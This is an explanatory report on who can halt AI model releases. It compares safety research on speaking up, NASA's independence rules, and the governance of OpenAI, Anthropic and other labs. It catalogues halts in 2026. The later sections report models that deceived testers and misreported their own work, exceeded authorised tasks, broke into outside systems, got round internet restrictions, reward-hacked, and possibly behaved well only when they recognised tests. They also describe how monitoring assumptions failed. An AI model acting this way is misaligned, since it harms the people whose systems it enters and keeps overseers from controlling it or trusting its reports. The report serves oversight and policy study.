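Even a sensible objector can get a bad reputation. An engineer who stops every launch with a 13 per cent risk of disaster is making good decisions, but about seven out of eight of those launches would have been fine. Colleagues who judge each stop by what would probably have happened will think the engineer is nearly always wrong.

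### What studies of speaking up have found

Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees in several industries for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003). Thirty-four said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with their boss. The most common reason was a fear that others would see them as troublemakers or complainers. The sample is small, and some of the 34 may have felt this way only once, so the study shows that silence is common but not how often each person stays silent.

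The closest thing to an intervention rate for industrial work comes from a 2010 survey of more than 2,600 employees by Phillip Ragain and colleagues, who are safety consultants. On average, employees said they stepped in on about 39 per cent of the unsafe acts and conditions they saw. People may overstate how often they intervene, and the consultants sell training in how to do it. Most of the unsafe acts were presumably minor, so the figure is weak evidence of how often an engineer would delay a launch.

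Accident records suggest that rank affects whether people challenge a mistake. In 1994, the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 major airline accidents and found that crew members had failed to monitor or challenge one another's mistakes in 31 of them. The captain was flying in about 80 per cent of the accidents, although captains and first officers usually share the flying about equally. This may be because first officers find it harder to correct a captain than the reverse, but captains may also take over when conditions are difficult, which would produce the same pattern.

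Experiments can separate such causes better. In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues had a stranger pose as a doctor, telephone 22 nurses and order twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. Twenty-one were on their way to give it when an observer stopped them. Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the test in 1977 with a drug the nurses knew and colleagues they could consult, and only two of 18 were ready to obey. The studies differed in several ways, so nobody can say which difference mattered. Still, knowledge and a colleague to talk to, both of which Boisjoly had, seem to help people resist an order.

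Telling people to speak up may not be enough. Daniel Raemer and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 71 practising anaesthetists to take a workshop on speaking up either before or after a simulated operation in which colleagues made questionable decisions. The workshop made no significant difference. Afterwards, the doctors said they had held back because they were unsure there was a problem, respected the other person's experience or expected repercussions.

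This study had the strongest design of the group, but it tested one short course with simulated patients, and its results may not apply to decisions such as whether to stop a rocket launch. Research on stop-work authority itself is more limited and consists mostly of interviews and surveys. There is no good estimate of how many accidents stop-work authority prevents.

### Can an organisation overcome these problems?

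Researchers have disagreed since the 1980s about whether organisations can overcome the obstacles to stopping. Todd La Porte, one of a group that studied aircraft carriers, thought that some do. In *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), he and Paula Consolini explained how, drawing on carriers, air traffic control and an electricity company. In quiet periods, people follow rank. When the work speeds up, whoever has the relevant skill takes charge, and in an emergency everyone follows a plan they have rehearsed.

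Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe turned such observations into general advice in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001). They wrote that reliable organisations search for small failures, distrust simple explanations, pay close attention to daily operations, practise recovering from mistakes, and give expertise more weight than seniority.

The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. *Normal Accidents* (1984) argues that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways that nobody foresaw and that operators can't immediately understand. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that each event follows so quickly from the last that there is no time to pause. Perrow thought that no organisation could both give people on the spot the freedom to use their judgement, which complexity requires, and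 keep the strict central control that tight coupling requires.

Perrow also warned that extra safety devices can cause accidents. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a piece of metal that designers had added as a late safety measure came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by studying how the United States handled its nuclear weapons. No weapon had ever gone off by accident, which seemed to support La Porte's side. But Sagan found many close calls that the official record had played down. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota shot at a figure, probably a bear, that was climbing a fence. A faulty alarm then sent pilots in Wisconsin running to aircraft armed with nuclear missiles, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. Sagan argued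 that organisations learn poorly from such events because people who fear blame have reasons to hide them.

La Porte replied in 1994 that his group had described how certain organisations worked and had never claimed they were immune to accidents. Other critics questioned whether aircraft carriers were a fair test of Perrow's theory. Nancy Leveson and colleagues pointed out in 2009 that a carrier in peacetime can often postpone flying if conditions look dangerous, so it is less tightly coupled than it seems.

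Andrew Hopkins (1999) objected that the complexity and coupling in Perrow's theory are hard to measure and that few accidents clearly fit it. Even Three Mile Island, Perrow's main example, had a precedent. A similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio reactor 18 months earlier, and operators there made a similar mistake, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island.

The evidence doesn't settle the dispute. La Porte's group chose organisations with good records and didn't compare them with similar ones that failed. Perrow and Sagan mostly explained events after they had happened. The board used both theories in 2003. It thought NASA should adopt the habits of reliable organisations but not assume that another layer of protection always helps.

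An AI company can partly choose how tightly coupled its operations are. A planned release is loosely coupled, since the company can usually delay it. Thousands of agents working at machine speed are much closer to Perrow's worst case, and people may not be able to understand a problem in time to stop it. The company can give its staff more time by running fewer agents at once or by requiring human approval for certain actions.

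### Three tests of independence

Good habits may also fail if the people checking a project depend on the people running it. Rosenbacke and colleagues explain that when software could endanger astronauts, NASA requires its checkers to be independent in three ways. In 2003, the shuttle's safety staff were not fully independent in any of them.

| Test | What it requires | The shuttle's safety staff in 2003 |
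|---|---|---|
| Technical | People who did not build the system analyse it for themselves | Could not do detailed analyses of their own |
| Managerial | Separate managers decide what to check and whom to tell | One official in Houston represented the space centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters |
| Financial | The project cannot cut the checkers' budget | The shuttle programme bought safety services from NASA's centres |

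Passing one test of independence is not enough. Checkers with a secure budget but no analysis of their own can only comment on what the project's engineers show them. Skilled checkers who answer to the project's manager may find a problem but be unable to report it to anyone else. NASA had received similar warnings in 1986, 1990 and 2000. In 2002, a task force also said that NASA had no truly independent safety body with the authority to halt a critical part of a mission.

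The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *CAIB recommendations* (2003), in a summary carried by Spaceflight Now, called for an independent Technical Engineering Authority with complete control over technical requirements and any waivers to them. A manager under pressure to launch could then no longer waive a restriction six times in a row.

The board used other organisations as models. The US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, which separates technical authority from programme management, had run reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without an accident. The Air Force had an independent company verify its rockets before launch, and 2.9 per cent of them failed, compared with 14.6 per cent of commercial rockets. These comparisons are suggestive at best, because the organisations also differed in equipment, training and budgets.

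NASA gave its engineers and safety staff more independence after Columbia. In June 2006 its chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, advised against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might still break off. During Columbia's flight, O'Connor had left the decision about pictures to the shuttle's managers. This time the objection reached NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, who had to answer it. Scolese and O'Connor could not forbid the launch, and Griffin overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew safely in July, though one safe flight doesn't show that Griffin was right.

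### Why a count of stops is a poor measure of safety

Rosenbacke and colleagues warn against judging whether stop authority works by how often people use it. People may stop work often because they are watching carefully or because poor work earlier on keeps producing problems, and they may rarely stop it because there is little to stop or because they are afraid.

Suppose two companies each consider 50 releases. Ten of the first company's models are dangerous, and it stops six of them. Only one of the second company's models is dangerous, and it stops that one. The first company stopped six times as many releases, but it also released four dangerous models, while the second released none.

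In a 1996 study of medication errors in eight hospital units, Amy Edmondson expected better teams to make fewer mistakes, but the units with more open leaders had higher recorded error rates. She thought nurses in those units were more willing to report mistakes. Eight units were too few to prove this, but the possibility is a good reason to be suspicious of a low error count.

A clean record can also mislead people when it covers a different kind of risk. On the day of the explosion, managers were visiting the Deepwater Horizon to praise its crew for seven years without an injury that kept anyone off work. That record reflected care about falls and crushed fingers, but it was almost no guide to the risk of a blowout.

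Rosenbacke and colleagues think the number of stops is less informative than the number of decisions that changed after someone challenged them, before a stop became necessary. Outsiders also learn more from the reasons for each stop than from the total. However, a company could inflate the number of changed decisions with trivial objections, so someone independent would have to read the records.

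A company could also run drills. It might give its reviewers 20 test reports, five of which contain planted signs of serious danger, without telling them which. It could then count the dangers they miss and the false alarms they raise. The drill would be more realistic if a senior manager pressed for a launch while the reviewers were deciding.

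## Who can stop a release at the leading AI companies?

At OpenAI the chief executive decides whether to release a model, and at Anthropic the chief executive decides together with a risk officer. Both companies also have bodies that can overrule these decisions in some circumstances. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft have published much less about who could overrule a release decision.

Companies describe their decision procedures in their safety frameworks, which are mostly voluntary and also contain their capability thresholds. A company's charter or an agreement with a state government may grant stronger powers than the framework does, so the framework alone doesn't show who could stop a launch.

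### OpenAI's advisers and its chief executive

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. A model reaches the High threshold in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat, and OpenAI then needs adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches a Critical threshold if it could create a new kind of danger, and OpenAI then needs safeguards even while developing it.

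A release decision at OpenAI starts with tests. Staff summarise the results in a Capabilities Report and describe the planned protections in a Safeguards Report. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from several parts of the company. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. It can recommend the release, recommend stronger safeguards or a more limited release, or ask for more evidence about the safeguards.

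The recommendation then goes to the chief executive, or someone the chief executive has designated, who makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. For example, if the group thinks a model's protections against biological misuse are too weak, the chief executive can order more work on them or launch the model anyway. The group can't delay the launch by taking its time, because the chief executive can decide without it. OpenAI states that the group has no ability to "filibuster".

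The group also depends on the chief executive, whom it advises. The chief executive or a designate appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the final decision within the group. A member who objected too often might not be reappointed. The group would not meet the standard of managerial independence that NASA uses for its software checkers. OpenAI did not name the members in the framework, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, so outsiders could not look into their other roles at the company.

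In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-written summary of press coverage. This may change the quality of the evidence given to the people who approve releases, though it does not change who those people are.

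For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish what it tested, the results and its reasons for going ahead, though it may redact some of this. Employees can ask for a summary of the advisory group's recommendation. OpenAI doesn't promise to tell the public whether the chief executive followed it.

The framework also contains a stop that doesn't depend on anyone's advice. If a model reaches a Critical threshold, OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company concluded on 7 August that its Astra models might have Critical hacking abilities. OpenAI tightened security, kept many Astra jobs paused and promised to revise the framework. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups critical of OpenAI, objected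 in September that the text still dated from April 2025 and contained no Critical standard, although OpenAI had restarted its largest training run on 28 August. OpenAI could reply that it had introduced strict safeguards for Astra outside that document. Under the framework, OpenAI's own management settles such questions unless the board steps in.

Breaking this rule might not be illegal. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets Californian and European requirements, but it still called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach. Not For Private Gain found that the newer document leaves out the commitment to halt at a Critical threshold and the advisory group's responsibility for judging safeguards, and mostly covers models that OpenAI releases. The coalition says that breaking the newer framework exposes OpenAI to penalties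 under California's SB-53. If that is right, the Preparedness Framework, which contains OpenAI's clearest promise to stop, has less legal force than the newer document.

### The committee that can overrule OpenAI's management

In September 2024 OpenAI turned its Safety and Security Committee into an independent committee of the board. Its chair is Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leaders brief the committee on safety tests before major releases, and the committee and the full board can delay a release until the company has dealt with their concerns. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left the committee that year.

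The committee's authority became part of a legal settlement in October 2025. OpenAI was reorganising its business as a public benefit corporation, which can make profits but must also pursue a stated public purpose. The original nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the reorganisation in return for 20 concessions, by Not For Private Gain's count. OpenAI agreed that directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions. It also agreed that the committee, which belongs to the foundation's board, could require the company to reduce risks, if necessary by halting a release.

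That is a power to forbid, but other accounts describe a weaker role for the committee. Under the Preparedness Framework, which predates the agreements, the committee can review decisions and demand information, but only the full board can reverse a decision. Kolter told the journalist O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He also thought the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had, and would not say whether it had ever used them.

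Six months later, in May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He said it had also caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review, and had met no pushback. This testimony is better evidence than a policy because it shows that the committee sees some models before release and that management has waited when asked. It doesn't show what would happen if management refused. The public also doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or why.

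Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can supervise OpenAI properly. The committee's members work part-time, and the coalition found no public sign that the foundation employs anyone to help them. OpenAI has to give the foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs, but has not disclosed what it provides. A committee without its own analysts has to rely on what the company shows it, much as the space shuttle's safety staff did.

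The committee also overlaps with the company's board. In late 2025, all of the committee's four members except Kolter sat on that board too. The agreements required a second director to serve only on the foundation's board by late October 2026. The OpenAI Foundation has announced that Paul Christiano, formerly of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is joining its board and the committee. Christiano will attend the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer, which appears to meet the requirement.

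Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how far the committee's authority extends. OpenAI hasn't published the contract that gives the committee its right of approval, or explained which decisions count as matters of safety and security. This matters because a power over releases would not have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face during internal tests. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs.

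The coalition opposed the reorganisation, and several of its complaints are about missing information rather than known failures. The committee may have help that OpenAI has not announced. But OpenAI could settle most of these doubts by publishing the contract and a list of the committee's staff.

### Two signatures at Anthropic

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the earlier commitment to pause, which Anthropic dropped when it rewrote the policy in February.

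Anthropic's specialists assess the dangers of its models and draft a Risk Report. They must cover each threat and the safeguards against it, and explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Other staff look for gaps and weak reasoning in the draft, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The report and comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's scaling policy. Together they decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether plans to develop or release models can go ahead.

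The officer has a stronger position than OpenAI's advisory group, because Anthropic needs the officer's approval and the officer could apparently block a decision by refusing to sign. However, Anthropic doesn't explain in the policy what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree, or who can dismiss the officer. If the chief executive can, the officer's veto may not hold in a serious dispute.

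Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not for each launch, and may release several models in between. It also publishes a risk analysis of any new model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The officer's duties include approving "relevant" release decisions, but Anthropic does not define which decisions are relevant.

Anthropic's chief executive and the officer normally make a decision before telling the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body. They must share the decision promptly, but they don't have to wait for a reply. Stelling and colleagues found that under the previous policy, the Trust received a release decision before Anthropic went ahead. The current policy doesn't require this, so on paper the trustees have less chance to object in time.

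The board and the Trust must agree beforehand in one situation, when a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other companies. Both must then explicitly approve the Risk Report, so either can block the plan. They can't block a plan on the grounds that they are unconvinced by Anthropic's argument that its models are safe in themselves. Anthropic doesn't specify who judges whether a decision relies heavily on the argument about other companies. If the chief executive and the officer do, they can influence whether they need anyone else's approval.

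Outside reviewers can criticise a release decision but cannot delay it. Anthropic must commission a review if a report covers a model that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewers may receive the report up to a week after the board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the right to request a review and to approve the choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). This helps the trustees judge a decision, though the model may already have been released by the time they read the review.

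### What Anthropic's Trust and founders control

Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees have backgrounds in fields such as AI safety and national security. The Trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

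The trustees can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. If the chief executive and the officer approved a dangerous launch, the trustees would have to persuade the directors to intervene or replace enough of them with people who would. They might do this in time if Anthropic had announced the launch months ahead, but probably not if it was due the next morning. The Trust is therefore better placed to change who runs Anthropic than to stop a particular release.

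Anthropic's seven co-founders will also have power over the company as shareholders. Its filing for a stock market listing, published in October 2026, shows that they will control 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters through a company they own together. A majority of the seven decides how to cast those votes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Any four of them can therefore outvote all the other shareholders combined. The seven include Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president.

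Shareholders don't normally decide what a company launches, so the founders' voting majority doesn't give them a vote on each release, but it does affect how much pressure managers feel. Other investors couldn't use their votes to force a change of course, whether they objected to Anthropic holding back a profitable model or thought it was being reckless. The Trust elects a majority of the directors, and the founders can't use their votes to choose them.

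Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists its members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy does not mention this committee, and so gives it no power to forbid a release.

### What other employees can do

Under both companies' policies, employees who think a launch is dangerous can report it but can't stop it. OpenAI's staff can raise concerns about possible violations of its framework. Anthropic's staff can report concerns anonymously, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. If a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one board member must receive it. Anthropic also gives the full Risk Report to at least 200 employees, who can then notice if the public version is misleading.

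These are powers to warn, mainly about breaches of the policy. An employee who believes that Anthropic followed every step and still reached the wrong answer has fewer grounds for a report. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts gives some staff more authority over training and testing, but the company has not extended the rule to launches.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

Stelling and colleagues also examined the frameworks of the other four companies, as they stood in 2025. Google DeepMind referred only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", without naming them or explaining whether they advise or decide. Meta mentioned a leadership team and set clear criteria for going ahead. It promised to stop development if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Meta could continue with a dangerous model if people could already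 cause the same harm another way.

xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system whose risks were "material and unjustifiable", which leaves the decision to xAI, and its procedure for approving releases was vague. Microsoft was the only one of the 12 companies in the study that clearly assigned responsibility for particular risks, in its case to senior executives. It also had a Chief Responsible AI Officer, but did not clearly define that person's duties.

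Judging by the study, none of these four companies named a body that could forbid a release against the chief executive's wishes. Their boards presumably could, since a board can generally overrule or replace the people who run a company. But a board with no agreed role in releases may not hear about a dangerous one until it is too late.

The table leaves out that general power of boards and includes only powers that companies have set out for safety decisions.

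| Company | Adviser | Decider | Power to forbid | Independence from the chief executive | Public record of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designate | Safety and Security Committee; full board | Low for the advisory group, whose members the chief executive or a designate appoints; higher for the committee, which Altman has left | Committee formally requested two delays by May 2026 |
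| Anthropic | Internal specialists, sometimes outside reviewers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Officer, apparently; board and Trust only if the case relies on other companies' risks | Unclear for the officer, a member of staff; high for the trustees | No known refusal |
| Google DeepMind | Unnamed "governance bodies", role unclear | Not clear | No body named | Not clear | None known |
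| Meta | Company leaders from several fields | Leadership team | No body named | Low, since the team is part of management | None known |
| xAI | No body named | Not clear | No body named | Not clear | None known |
| Microsoft | Chief Responsible AI Officer, role unclear | Senior executives | No body named | Low, since they are part of management | None known |

### How the frameworks scored

In a study published in December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One group of criteria covered governance, meaning who makes decisions, who challenges them and who checks the result. The median score for governance was 20 per cent.

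| Company | Procedure for deciding on a release | Management risk committee | Executive risk officer | Board risk committee | Governance overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75% | 0% | 75% | 25% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 75% | 0% | 0% | 90% | 35% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 0% | 25% | 10% or less | 25% |
| xAI | 10% | 0% | 0% | 10% or less | 16% |
| Meta | 75% | 25% | 0% | 10% or less | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 50% or more | 0% | 0% | 10% or less | 12% |

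Companies did best on their procedures for deciding whether to go ahead, with ten of the 12 scoring at least 50 per cent. They did worst on management risk committees, where the median was zero. G42, which SaferAI had helped with its policy, was the exception, scoring 90 per cent for a governance board whose members include its general counsel and its head of technology risk.

A company can score well for procedure even if nobody can stop its chief executive. OpenAI earned 75 per cent for a procedure in which the chief executive makes the final decision. It also scored 90 per cent for having an advisory committee, which the chief executive can ignore. The study covered that weakness under a separate criterion, the ability to challenge management. OpenAI's 50 per cent on that criterion was the joint highest score, and seven companies scored 10 per cent or less.

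The researchers found that it was often unclear who made the final decision or had a veto. Many companies also used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, so an outsider could not predict what they would do. Seven of the 12 companies had no internal audit of how they managed AI risks, and none promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Anthropic has since moved towards this by promising that its external reviewers can publish criticism as long as they protect confidential information.

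Governance was also where the companies could improve most by copying one another. A company that adopted the best practice on every governance criterion would have scored 75 per cent, almost four times the median. Stelling and colleagues suggest this is because banks, airlines and nuclear plants worked out long ago how to run risk committees and audits, whereas nobody can yet reliably measure some AI risks. They also warn that companies behind the frontier may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

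## When have AI companies stopped, and what do the cases show?

OpenAI and Anthropic reported at least nine halts in 2026 that nobody outside the companies had ordered. Most stopped training, testing or use inside the company. The companies withheld a finished model from the general public in only two cases, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

| Halt in 2026 | What set it off | How long it lasted | Condition for resuming |
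|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic reverses part of Mythos Preview's training, February | Signs of cheating during training | Three days of training lost | Changes to the training tasks |
| Anthropic freezes its training tasks, April | Faulty tasks, arriving faster than staff could check them | About a month | A new certificate for every repaired task |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview, April | The model's hacking ability | Nine weeks until a similar model went on general release | Stronger safeguards |
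| OpenAI withdraws an internal model from its staff, before July | Unwanted actions during internal use | Not public | New tests and monitoring |
| OpenAI pauses training of its latest models, by August | The Hugging Face incident and Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks, but longer for the largest run | Tighter security and monitoring |
| Anthropic pauses risky training and hacking tests, summer | Break-ins by its models during tests | Several weeks for the training | Automatic blocking, and manual review of some tasks |
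| OpenAI pauses training and tool use, September | An agent got round internet restrictions | Up to 11 days | A repair and further security tests |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Deception and unauthorised actions in tests | Permanent for that model | None |
| Anthropic suspends internet access in internal tests, October | Unintended actions on real websites | Unclear | Unclear |

The companies mostly write "we" when they report these decisions, so outsiders seldom know which person or committee ordered a halt. The companies have also given few figures for the cost of halting.

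### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and build it into ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the launch, and the company confirmed it later that day, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, had spoken to the newspaper, so a leak probably did not force the company to confirm the decision.

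*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that, in tests, the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done. The model also went beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back. Digital Trends adds that it sometimes used outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe.

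GPT-6.1 had become less likely to quit before finishing a task, and this improvement may be connected to the fault. An agent that works around obstacles finishes more tasks, but some obstacles are deliberate restrictions. Jain said OpenAI still finds it hard to get this balance right. The company therefore gave up a model that was probably better at some of the work customers pay for, just before its developer conference.

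Neither Rai nor Digital Trends names the person who made the decision. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Sam Altman or someone he had designated would have made it. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" but did not specify the standard it had to meet.

OpenAI did have at least one numerical test for this kind of behaviour. After the Hugging Face incident, it began testing whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without its usual safeguards. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, never did, and OpenAI called it "our most aligned model". Less than four weeks later, the company cancelled the next version because it strayed too far, which shows that good behaviour in one version doesn't guarantee it in the next.

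The perfect score may also have made GPT-6 Astra look safer than it was. The AI policy publication Transformer noted that the model was remarkably good at recognising tests and might have been behaving well to pass them. If so, GPT-6.1 could have been the more dangerous model, or the tests could simply have caught its faults and missed GPT-6 Astra's.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven weeks after it cancelled GPT-6.1. In September the company planned to find out why the model had got worse and to keep refining the underlying model. Training of its most capable models was on hold until 1 October, so any retraining had to fit into roughly six weeks. That may have been enough time to fix the problem, or OpenAI may have accepted slightly more of the same behaviour in order to release the new model.

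To tell these apart, an outsider would need both models' results on the same tests and a pass mark that OpenAI had set before it trained the newer one. Because Jain gave no pass mark, the cancellation is little use as a standard for judging GPT-6.2. Even those results could still mislead, because retraining a model on the kind of case it failed may teach it to pass those tests without making it more honest elsewhere. Some of the tests should therefore be ones that nobody used during the retraining.

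### OpenAI's pauses in training and internal use

The internal model that OpenAI took offline earlier in the year could work alone for very long periods. A limited number of staff were using it under supervision when it began taking unwanted actions that the company's tests had not caught. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. They then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be minor. It then restored access for some staff.

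This is a good example of a hold because few people were using the model, OpenAI could withdraw it, and staff tested the repair before they restored access. But they replayed only a small set of situations they already knew about. OpenAI published the account on 20 July to support releasing models gradually. The same day, its staff discovered that other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face.

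After that discovery, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research systems, and let each kind of work resume once it met new security rules. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success, on the models it planned to release next. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that its new monitoring, which continues after the pause, used about a fifth as much computing power as the models it was checking.

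OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra and changed the terms of its release. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading company slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI initially planned to let only a group of testers use the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

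Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the August pause a positive sign and a possible guide for later cases (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, also thought the effort was genuine, but added that more researchers would have left without it. Several senior safety staff had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, Jain's predecessor as head of safety systems. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, was less satisfied and wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down" (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026).

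The new controls failed in September. OpenAI considered that month's incident much less serious than some earlier ones, but it responded with a wider halt, stopping all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. According to OpenAI's explanation, quoted in Business Standard, its argument that training was safe had assumed that a model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. An agent had now shown the first assumption to be false. Other runs depended on the same assumption, so it made sense to stop them all, however little harm that agent had done.

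Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own restrictions. They found previously unknown flaws, some serious enough to let agents reach the internet, so the pause had practical value. OpenAI made repairs and resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* counts the days from 20 September, when staff stopped the first run. Staff paused the other work later, so the wider halt was probably shorter than 11 days.

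OpenAI itself decided that it had met its condition for resuming, and announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after the event. A day earlier, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had published weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems in a separate review. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

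### What Anthropic undid, and what it missed

In February 2026, while Anthropic was training Mythos Preview, its staff noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding many disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Both were signs of reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to earn the reward without doing the task properly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of training, returned to a copy saved before the model learned these habits, and changed the tasks.

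Going back to a saved copy of a model removes a bad habit more thoroughly than training it out, which may only teach the model to hide it. It also loses little training if somebody notices the habit early. But in an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic detected a tendency to cheat only late in training.

By spring, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. It had also accidentally trained some models on their own chain of thought, which can teach a model to conceal its reasoning. In April it froze all changes to its training tasks for about a month while staff rebuilt the system. They found faults in more than 10 per cent of the tasks and restored those only after repairing them. In a related effort, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. Each team had to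 meet strict criteria before it could return to its previous work.

Nobody can normally observe what a halt prevented, but an experiment by Anthropic comes close to showing it. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real tasks in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own rewards. The same model before this training, and several that Anthropic had already released, did nothing as bad. This is decent evidence that faulty tasks can make a model dangerous and that removing them is worth a delay. It doesn't show how much harm the April freeze prevented, because faulty tasks were concentrated in the experimental model's training, whereas most tasks in normal training were sound.

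Anthropic concedes that the clean-up was incomplete. Its monitors flagged some faulty tasks that human reviewers then dismissed as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in training. OpenAI's on-call staff made the same kind of mistake on 27 June. Anthropic's clean-up also overlooked tests run by outside organisations, in which its models broke into real companies' systems. After discovering the break-ins, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests, briefly paused its own, and halted its riskier training for several weeks. Most of the training had resumed by 31 August.

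On 9 October Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including US government sites, during tests and internal use. It considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension makes the tests safer to run, though probably less realistic for a model that customers will use online.

### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

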